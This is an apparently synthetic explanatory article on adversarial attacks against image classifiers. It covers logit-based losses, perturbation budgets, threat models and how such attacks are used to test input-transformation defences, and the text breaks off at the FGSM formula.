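# Adversarial attacks on a classifier's logits and how they are used to test input-transformation defences

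## Logits, adversarial examples and transformation defences

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In image recognition, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, but the classifier labels it a dog. One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and transforms the input first, for instance by JPEG compression, random resizing or regeneration with a generative model. The transformation is meant to remove the alteration so that the classifier gives the right label. Researchers test such a defence by attacking it, and the standard attacks use the classifier's logits, which are the scores it computes for each class.

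### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a common test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. One image x is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The network passes them through its layers and ends with one score per class. These scores are the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

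$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose there are only three classes, and a photograph's logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the label is cat. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit is always the label. To change the label, an attacker has to make some wrong class's logit higher than the true class's.

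Attackers adapt a method used to train networks. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on an image with true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. In training, the images stay fixed, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each weight. Training then moves the weights against the gradient to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the same algorithm, backpropagation, to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one per colour value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Moving the image along the gradient increases the loss.

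Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past linear filters. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks. Their main case was malware in PDF files, and they kept each altered sample within a maximum distance of the original. Late in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They produced one for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and many of the images also fooled networks that had not been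 used to make them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then introduced a one-step attack and an explanation of why it works.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation starts from a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who can change each of n values by at most ε can raise the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The possible increase therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each change stays the same. With ε = 8/255, it is about 96 times the average weight for a CIFAR-10 image and more than 4,700 times for a 224 by 224 colour image. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard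 to read but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

### The perturbation budget

Write f for the classifier. An adversarial example for an image x with true label y is an image x′ that lies within a distance ε of x and has f(x′) ≠ y. The number ε is the perturbation budget. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, so that f(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out, people who propose attacks therefore tend to report targeted ones, and people who propose defences tend to report untargeted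 ones, since each side is then making the stronger claim. The number of classes matters here too. ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, includes many dog breeds, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used targeted attacks on it because turning a German shepherd into a Doberman proves little. (In older work "targeted" can also mean an attack on particular samples or users, whatever the resulting error.)

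Distance needs a definition, and two are standard. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - x'_i|$$

The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image file normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale.

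The two norms permit different changes. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose entries Bunzel (2026) analysed in *VanillaBench*, sets an L2 budget of 0.5 for the same images, which rules this change out. But the L2 budget would allow an attacker to move one colour value halfway across its range and leave the rest alone, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Papers also report L2 on different scales. Athalye and colleagues normalise by the number of pixels, and others divide by the L2 norm of the original image, so an "L2 of 0.005" given without its scale cannot be compared with RobustBench's 0.5.

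Neither norm matches human perception well, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within a limit on either. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but still defend using the norms. They argue that a system that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although robustness within that budget does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. The norms also make the question of robustness precise enough to answer.

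For a fixed budget, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly with no attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data for the 8/255 budget has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Of the 10,000 test images, it labels 9,360 correctly with no attack, and the attack makes it mislabel 1,832 of those. Images that the model mislabels even without an attack lower both figures. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate, which is just under 20% here if it counts only the images that the model first labelled correctly.

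### Putting a transformation in front

A transformation defence applies a function g to an image x before passing it to the classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five choices of g, including JPEG compression, in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. The approach is attractive because it is practical to apply, as the same g can be used with any classifier, often without retraining. The function should leave an ordinary image nearly unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, and still destroy the attacker's perturbation.

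A defence of this kind may aim to restore the correct label, so that f(g(x′)) = y. Guo and colleagues instead aim to make the prediction on the altered image equal the prediction on the clean one. These goals differ when the classifier mislabels the clean image, because perfectly restoring that image also reproduces the wrong label.

A detector can reject an adversarial image without identifying its correct label, and the attacker then has to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. Detection became popular because restoring correct labels had proved so hard, but Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detectors they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Detectors also wrongly reject ordinary images. Two closely related designs had to reject 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images to catch 70% of the attacks, even though the attacker in that test did not know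 about the detector.

Any g can also lower clean accuracy. If g returned the same grey square for every input, no perturbation could change the system's answer, but the system would be right about only one CIFAR-10 image in ten. Real transformations face a milder form of this problem. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which studies compression as a defence, explains that compression must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without removing the content that the classifier needs. Adversarial training, the main rival approach, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, also reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, compared with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

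### What the attacker knows

A threat model defines the attacker's goal, budget and knowledge. The goal is to cause a targeted or an untargeted error, and the budget is the set of changes the attacker may make. The terms for the attacker's knowledge are confusing.

In a white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, weights and any defence. If the defence draws random numbers when it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not their values. In a black-box setting, the attacker cannot look inside the system. The attacker may see the scores for each query, or only the final label, or may have to build examples on a different model and hope that they transfer. The type of access makes a large difference in practice. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compares eleven black-box attacks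 on eight classifiers of ballot marks. Square Attack, which needs to see scores, was the most effective on five of the eight, while gradient attacks transferred from another model mostly failed.

"Grey-box" has no settled meaning at all, and when a defence is involved even "black-box" shifts:

| Work | Grey-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Knows the input features and usually the type of model, but not its weights or training data | Can query the system and see labels or scores |
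| Guo and colleagues | Knows the classifier and its weights, but is unaware of the defence | Has no direct access to the classifier and transfers examples from another model |
| Räber and colleagues | Knows of the defence and can run it forwards, but cannot compute gradients through it | Can use the classifier's gradients, but is unaware of the defence |

Guo and colleagues thus use "grey-box" for the attacker that Räber and colleagues call "black-box". In the detector study, Carlini and Wagner use a third name, "zero-knowledge", for an attacker who does not know of the defence. A headline such as "stops 60% of grey-box attacks" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows how the paper defines "grey-box".

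The distinction between oblivious and adaptive attacks is more useful for transformation defences. An oblivious attack works on f alone and ignores g. An adaptive attack targets the whole of f(g(x)), and its designer has studied how the defence works and where it might break. Full access does not by itself make an attack adaptive, since an attacker who has every weight might still just run a stock attack at its default settings.

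Carlini and colleagues see no justification for a threat model in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and they consider withstanding such an attacker a bare minimum. Their reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's designers should assume the enemy knows the design. Any secret the defender keeps should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for the attacker to work out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions, but the fact that the system compresses its inputs does not. Testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is still useful as a quick first check, because a defence that fails it needs no further testing.

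### Why a failed attack proves little

A system is robust at x if f(g(x′)) = y for every image x′ within ε of x. One counterexample refutes a claim of robustness, however the attacker found it. A failed search does not settle the claim, because it checks only a few of the candidates. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which allows up to roughly 10^3,780 images.

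The same reasoning applies to robust accuracy. Let R* be the true share of test images that the system labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack can succeed only on images that have an adversarial example, and it generally misses some of them, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on R*. Räber and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 classifier behind one realistic image compressor kept 21.18% of ImageNet images at 8/255 under the best of their attacks. A better attack could lower that figure. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and proofs are much harder to obtain for networks of useful size.

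Two studies show how loose the upper bound can be. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all claimed to withstand white-box attack, and broke six completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences. Evaluation practice had improved by then, and almost all the defences came with adaptive attacks run by their inventors. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published figures, using attacks built from well-known techniques. The inventors' own attacks had been too weak, and readers could not tell this from the published figures.

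If a defence's designers claim that it withstands L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 3 does not refute that claim. Neither does one that stays within a budget set in another norm but exceeds 1.5 in L2. Carlini and colleagues accept that such examples are still worth publishing, since they may show that the defence is of little practical use.

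## Choosing the loss to maximise

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, and a tiny change to the pixels almost never flips it, so the label has no useful gradient. Attackers maximise a loss instead, and a poor choice of loss can make a weak classifier look strong. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one CIFAR-10 network with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the loss and returns it to the allowed set after each step. When they changed only the loss, the network's robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss.

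### Four losses and their gradients

Write ∇z_i for the gradient of logit i with respect to the image. Every loss below combines these same vectors, and the losses differ only in the weights. Cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating gives −∇z_y plus the average of all the ∇z_j, each weighted by its probability. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the terms regroup:

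$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, (\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y)$$

A step along this gradient raises every wrong logit relative to the true one, in proportion to that class's current probability.

The margin loss keeps only the strongest competitor. If m is the wrong class with the highest logit, then

$$\mathrm{M} = z_m - z_y, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{M} = \nabla z_m - \nabla z_y$$

M is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so its sign shows whether the attack has worked. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) counts a tie as an error, so its condition is that M is non-negative. Many papers call M the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner.

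Adding a constant to every logit leaves the label unchanged, and so does multiplying every logit by a positive number. Cross-entropy and the margin loss both ignore the addition, but both respond to the multiplication. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a loss that ignores both. They proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on,

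$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_m - z_y}{D}, \qquad D = z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$$

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\nabla z_m - \nabla z_y}{D} - \frac{z_m - z_y}{D^2}\,(\nabla z_{(1)} - \nabla z_{(3)})$$

For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0. It needs at least three classes. The targeted version replaces the strongest competitor with a chosen class t:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{D_t}, \qquad D_t = z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})$$

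$$\nabla_x\,\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{\nabla z_t - \nabla z_y}{D_t} - \frac{z_t - z_y}{D_t^2}\left(\nabla z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla z_{(3)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla z_{(4)}\right)$$

The denominator has to change because the old one equals the numerator in size when the target is the third-ranked class of a correctly classified image. The loss is then constant at −1 and its gradient is zero.

The name "DLR" can refer to different formulas. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) uses it for an expression with no denominator, which is the plain margin loss. That work switched from cross-entropy because an attack that maximised cross-entropy failed to bring one model's accuracy down to 0%, even after extensive tuning and with a budget of 255/255, which permits any image.

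### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The cross-entropy gradient is a sum of the differences ∇z_i − ∇z_y, weighted by the wrong-class probabilities p_i, which add up to 1 − p_y. Its length is therefore at most 1 − p_y times the length of the largest difference. As p_y approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero, even if the logits change steeply with the pixels.

Suppose a classifier gives four classes the logits (20, 5, 2, 0), with the true class first. The wrong classes have probabilities of about e⁻¹⁵, e⁻¹⁸ and e⁻²⁰, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the gradient is small but still usable. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the classifier's decision on any image, but it reduces the largest wrong-class probability to e⁻¹⁵⁰, about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Single precision, the 32-bit format in which most networks run, cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so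 the computer stores zero and the gradient gives the attack no direction to move in.

| Loss | Value at (20, 5, 2, 0) | Weight on ∇z_y | Value at (200, 50, 20, 0) | Weight on ∇z_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | −15 | −1 | −150 | −1 |
| DLR | −0.833 | −0.0093 | −0.833 | −0.00093 |
| Targeted DLR, second class as target | −0.789 | −0.011 | −0.789 | −0.0011 |

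The DLR weights fall tenfold in the second case, but each ∇z_i grows tenfold with the logits, so the gradient with respect to the image stays the same.

Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads by about 17. The term that pushes the true-class logit down then becomes zero, but the terms that push the wrong logits up stay nonzero until the lead is around 100.

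At these logits, the gradient of DLR puts a weight of +0.056 on the second class, −0.046 on the third and only −0.009 on the true class. Lowering the third logit enlarges the denominator, which brings the loss closer to zero without bringing the image closer to a wrong label. On a very confident network, part of a DLR attack's perturbation can go into lowering that logit.

Targeted attacks avoid the vanishing gradient at the start. An attacker aiming for class t can maximise log p_t, whose gradient is ∇z_t minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. When p_y is close to 1, this is roughly ∇z_t − ∇z_y, with no small factor to shrink it. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that the targeted cross-entropy gradient is strong while the network is confident in another class, weakens as that confidence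 drops, and vanishes once the network is confident in the target. The attack therefore stalls after it succeeds, which doesn't matter if any misclassification will do, but hinders an attacker who wants a high-confidence error that will transfer to another model or survive image processing.

### Seven objectives compared

The first systematic comparison of losses came from Carlini and Wagner in 2016. Their attacks were targeted and had no fixed budget. They looked for the smallest change δ that would produce the chosen label t, by minimising

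$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

Here f is an objective that should be zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs t, and the constant c balances the two terms. They tried seven choices of f, each with three ways of keeping pixel values in range. For each combination, they used 20 rounds of binary search to find c, with 10,000 optimisation steps per round, on 1,000 random instances. The figures below are for MNIST with random target classes, with pixel values clipped after each step. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10.

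| Objective | Computed from | Mean L2 change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | Probabilities | 4.11 | 100% |
| f2: highest other probability minus target probability, cut off at zero | Probabilities | 15.06 | 74% |
| f3: smoothed version of f2 | Probabilities | 15.84 | 74% |
| f4: 0.5 minus target probability, cut off at zero | Probabilities | 7.60 | 71% |
| f5: a logarithm of the target probability | Probabilities | 3.47 | 100% |
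| f6: highest other logit minus target logit, cut off at zero | Logits | 3.41 | 100% |
| f7: smoothed version of f6 | Logits | 3.43 | 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks, which makes f2 to f4 look better than they were, since each failed at least a quarter of the time. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer and note that earlier work had recommended it most, but f2 to f4 did worse in their own table. The logit margin, f6, performed best, and they built their attacks on it. The printed formula for f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it presumably contains a misprint.

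Their explanation concerns the constant c, which must exceed the inverse of the objective's gradient at the original image for the search to move away from it. For cross-entropy, they measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore roughly half a million times too large by the end, and the optimiser moves quickly towards the target class without keeping the change small. A logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial version, so one value of c can work throughout.

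This argument applies to attacks that trade distance against loss. Ozbulak and colleagues found evidence that cross-entropy can still give a good direction to step in. They made 1,000 targeted examples on an ImageNet network, rescaling the gradients so that every loss added the same amount of perturbation per step. Cross-entropy needed 55 steps on average to reach the target label, compared with 95 for a two-class logit loss like f6, and it also needed the least total L2 change. When they instead multiplied all the gradients by one fixed constant, the average for cross-entropy rose to 114 steps because its gradients shrank as the attack progressed.

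### How logit attacks defeated defensive distillation

Large logits were central to defensive distillation, an early defence proposed by Papernot and colleagues. It trains a first network with a softened softmax, which divides the logits by a temperature T, and then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's output probabilities, again at temperature T. In use, the second network runs at temperature 1. On MNIST, the reported success rate of attacks fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

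Carlini and Wagner traced the protection from defensive distillation to the size of the network's logits. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. In their measurements, the sum of the absolute logit values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. When the distilled network runs at temperature 1, without the division, its softmax outputs are 1 for one class and, after rounding, 0 for the others. Existing attacks computed their gradients through those probabilities and got zeros.

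For a targeted attack, this failure comes more from rounding than from the formula. As shown above, the gradient of log p_t is at full strength here, but a program that computes p_t first rounds that value to zero before taking the logarithm.

The attacks built on f6 succeeded on every image under all three norms that Carlini and Wagner tested. Distillation increased the mean L2 size of the required changes from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

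A small change to the loss provided a second way to break defensive distillation. Cutting the margin off at −κ instead of zero makes the optimiser continue until the target logit exceeds every other logit by κ. Examples made on an undefended network with κ = 40 fooled the distilled network almost every time.

An attack can use logits and still fail. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an older method, picks pixels to change by their effect on the logits, but it also failed on distilled networks because it counts every logit equally. If changing a pixel would add 10 to the target class's logit and 15 to the logit of a class with no chance of being predicted, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the second class does not affect the label. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax should restore the gradients, but the one-step gradient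 sign attack still did poorly after this change, for reasons that remained unexplained.

### Dividing one model's logits by a constant

Distillation enlarges the logits by design, but other networks can have large logits unintentionally. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change its decisions. Each time, they ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 and 1,000 test images. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits alone sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy.

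This appears to be the same model as the network at the start of this section, which had an accuracy of 79.12% under the cross-entropy attack and 40.07% under the margin-loss attack. Its clean accuracy is 81.30%, so the cross-entropy attack found adversarial examples for about 2% of images.

The margin loss doesn't share this weakness at ordinary scales, since its weights are always 1 and −1, though Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could still mask its gradient. They compared losses on 43 L-infinity models, using a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. They concluded that DLR is the safer choice, but it isn't always the stronger one. On the model just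 described, Yu and colleagues measured 45.10% robust accuracy with DLR, five points higher than with the margin loss. The weight that DLR puts on the third class may be part of the reason.

### When the loss matters less

Standard PGD under an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every colour value by the same amount, so multiplying the gradient by a positive number does not change the step. In the example with logits (20, 5, 2, 0), the cross-entropy gradient is tiny, but about 95% of its weight falls on the difference ∇z_m − ∇z_y, which is the margin gradient. The two losses would therefore move nearly every pixel in the same direction. Standard PGD for L2 budgets rescales each step to a fixed length, so the size of the gradient does not matter there either. Taking the sign does not help if the gradient has rounded to zero, as Ozbulak and colleagues stress,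 because the sign of zero is zero.

A large gap between an attack's success rates with cross-entropy and with the margin loss can point to a fault in the attack code. Tramèr and colleagues found such a gap in a paper on a detector of adversarial examples, which reported that PGD at a budget of 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. Differences of a few percentage points are normal, but this one was much larger, so they read the source code. They found that the PGD implementation never took the sign of the gradient, which made the length of each step depend on the size of the gradient. For cross-entropy, that size can be 10⁻⁵ or less when the network is confident and as large as 1 when the top two classes are nearly level, whereas the margin gradient tends to stay within one order of magnitude. The detector used the same code, because it judged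 an input by the number of PGD steps needed to change its label. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign included.

Adversarial training also narrows the differences between losses. Excluding the model with the vanishing gradients, Yu and colleagues tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and the margin loss gave results between 2.67 points lower and 0.97 points higher than cross-entropy. On all five of their MNIST networks, cross-entropy was slightly stronger than both the margin loss and DLR. With L2 budgets, cross-entropy and the margin loss differed by less than one point, and Croce and Hein also found only marginal differences between losses.

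### Fitting the loss to the decision

Correcting the scale of the logits does not always make an attack effective. In 2020, Pang and colleagues proposed a defence that replaces the usual training loss. The network maps an image x to a feature vector g(x) and predicts the class whose fixed centre μ_i is nearest. The centres come from the Max-Mahalanobis distribution, which gives the scheme its name. To evaluate the defence, Pang and colleagues treated the negative distances to the centres as logits, applied softmax and ran standard attacks on the cross-entropy loss.

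Tramèr and colleagues looked at those logits and found the largest near 0 and the rest near −200, a pattern that reminded them of distillation. Dividing by a large constant lowered the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. That was a warning sign, since the division changes no decision, but it was far from a break. They then dropped softmax and wrote down what the classifier does. To make it output class i, the attacker has to bring g(x) close to μ_i, so they minimised

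$$\|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

for each wrong class i in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. Some of that drop probably came from trying every wrong class, which strengthens most attacks. They left it as an exercise for the reader whether the ordinary margin loss would have done as well.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent when higher values always mean a stronger attack. If a loss is consistent, the image that maximises it within the budget is adversarial whenever any image within the budget is. An inconsistent loss can fail even without vanishing gradients, because an optimiser that found the true maximum could still return a correctly classified image.

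The margin loss passes this test. DLR does too, although it can rise while the margin stays the same if the third-largest logit falls. Cross-entropy passes when there are two classes, because it then equals log(1 + e^M) and rises with the margin M. With more classes it can fail. If the cross-entropy is below log 2, about 0.69, the label must be correct, since the true class has more than half the probability. If it is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the label must be wrong. Between those values, or from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes, the label can be right or wrong.

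*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a small example in which maximising cross-entropy fails to change the predicted class, while maximising the margin loss succeeds. The input has two values, x₁ and x₂, and the three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the logits are (1, 0, 0), and class 1 is correct. The attacker may move the input an L2 distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it reaches 0.970, but the logits are (0.2, 0, 0), so the classifier still predicts class 1. Maximising the margin loss moves the input diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43). The logits there are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier predicts class 3, although the cross-entropy is only 0.920. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point because it depends on the gaps to both wrong classes, whereas the attacker needs only one of them to overtake the correct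 class.

Some careful evaluations use inconsistent losses. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined trains a separate detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. In the paper that proposed the defence, the attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can do that by raising every detector's score equally, including the true class's, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to the highest other score, and repeated this for every wrong class. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, this reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. In a second version of the defence, which checks an ordinary classifier's answer against the matching detector, a similar change reduced it from 30% to 11%.

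Two other cases from the same study complicate the rule. In the first, an ensemble defence passed its outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack then took another logarithm, which made the computation numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary functions and switching to the margin loss cut the accuracy from a reported 57% to under 20%, and targeting each class with several restarts brought it under 5%. The problem was again numerical and had little to do with consistency. In the second, an ensemble of three networks decided by majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three sets of probabilities and maximised cross-entropy, although they knew this loss was inconsistent because two networks can outvote a third however confident it is. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they didn't need a better one.

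### Probability margins and newer losses

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, moved the margin from logits back to probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_m - p_y, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{PM} = p_y \nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_m \nabla_x(\log p_m)$$

The gradient of the probability margin is a weighted mixture of the gradients of untargeted cross-entropy and cross-entropy targeted at the strongest wrong class. With both weights equal to 1, the mixture is the gradient of the logit margin. In a comparison of four losses on 29 highly ranked robust models from RobustBench, using 100 steps of PGD, the probability margin gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model, 0.03 to 1.56 points below the best of the other three. The gain was largest on ImageNet, averaging 1.22 points. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy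 was 59.47% with cross-entropy, 59.80% with DLR, 59.31% with the logit margin and 57.97% with the probability margin.

This is the same quantity as f2 in the 2016 comparison, but untargeted, and f2 was among the worst of the seven. The results probably differ because the 29 models had all gone through adversarial training, while Carlini and Wagner used ordinary networks. When p_y is close to 1, both parts of the gradient vanish, the first because the cross-entropy gradient does and the second because p_m is close to 0. At logits of (20, 5, 2, 0), the weight on ∇z_y is about −6 × 10⁻⁷, hardly better than with cross-entropy. A transformation defence usually sits in front of an ordinary classifier, so the ranking on adversarially trained models may not apply to that classifier.

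Another fix keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits at every step. The MIFPE loss, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", divides all the logits by the current gap between the top two, treating the gap as a constant when differentiating. The example logits become (1.33, 0.33, 0.13, 0), and the weight on the true class goes from −3 × 10⁻⁷ to −0.48, not counting the factor of 1/15 that the rescaling adds to the gradient. Yu and colleagues' T-MIFPE adds a further factor, recomputed at each step to minimise the relative rounding error. It would be about 1.4 in this example.

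A second table in Xie and colleagues includes MIFPE, which beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models under plain PGD. The probability margin did better once Xie and colleagues built it into a two-stage attack with the same number of steps. The 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues omits the probability margin but compares the other losses with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks. All figures in the table are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

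| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large adversarially trained network | 91.10 | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| CIFAR-10, the model with vanishing gradients | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| CIFAR-10, network trained to enlarge its margins | 83.28 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
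| MNIST, adversarially trained network | 99.35 | 93.06 | 93.19 | 93.63 | 93.08 | 93.07 | 90.85 |

The extra factor in T-MIFPE improves the result by at most 0.2 points on any of the CIFAR-10 networks. Both rescaled losses do well on all the networks, and Yu and colleagues take this as proof that rounding errors caused cross-entropy's weaker results. That is surely right for the second network, but it is less clear for the first, because rescaling also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes, and so changes the direction of each step. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the reduction in rounding errors.

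On the third network, every loss gives a robust accuracy more than seven points higher than AutoAttack does, and cross-entropy beats both the margin loss and DLR. AutoAttack uses at least 4,900 iterations, compared with 100 here, targets nine wrong classes in turn, and includes two attacks that search in a different way. A single short run with a good loss would have put the network's robust accuracy at 47%, when the true figure is below 40%.

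## Running the gradient search

Once the attacker has chosen a loss, they search for an image within the budget that makes the loss large. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, which gives the best perturbation if the loss is linear across the whole budget. Its iterated forms, including projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps and recompute the gradient before each one, so they can follow a loss that curves. FGSM and PGD test whether an attack succeeds at a fixed budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead estimates the budget an attacker would need by searching for the smallest change that causes an error.

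### A single step

FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

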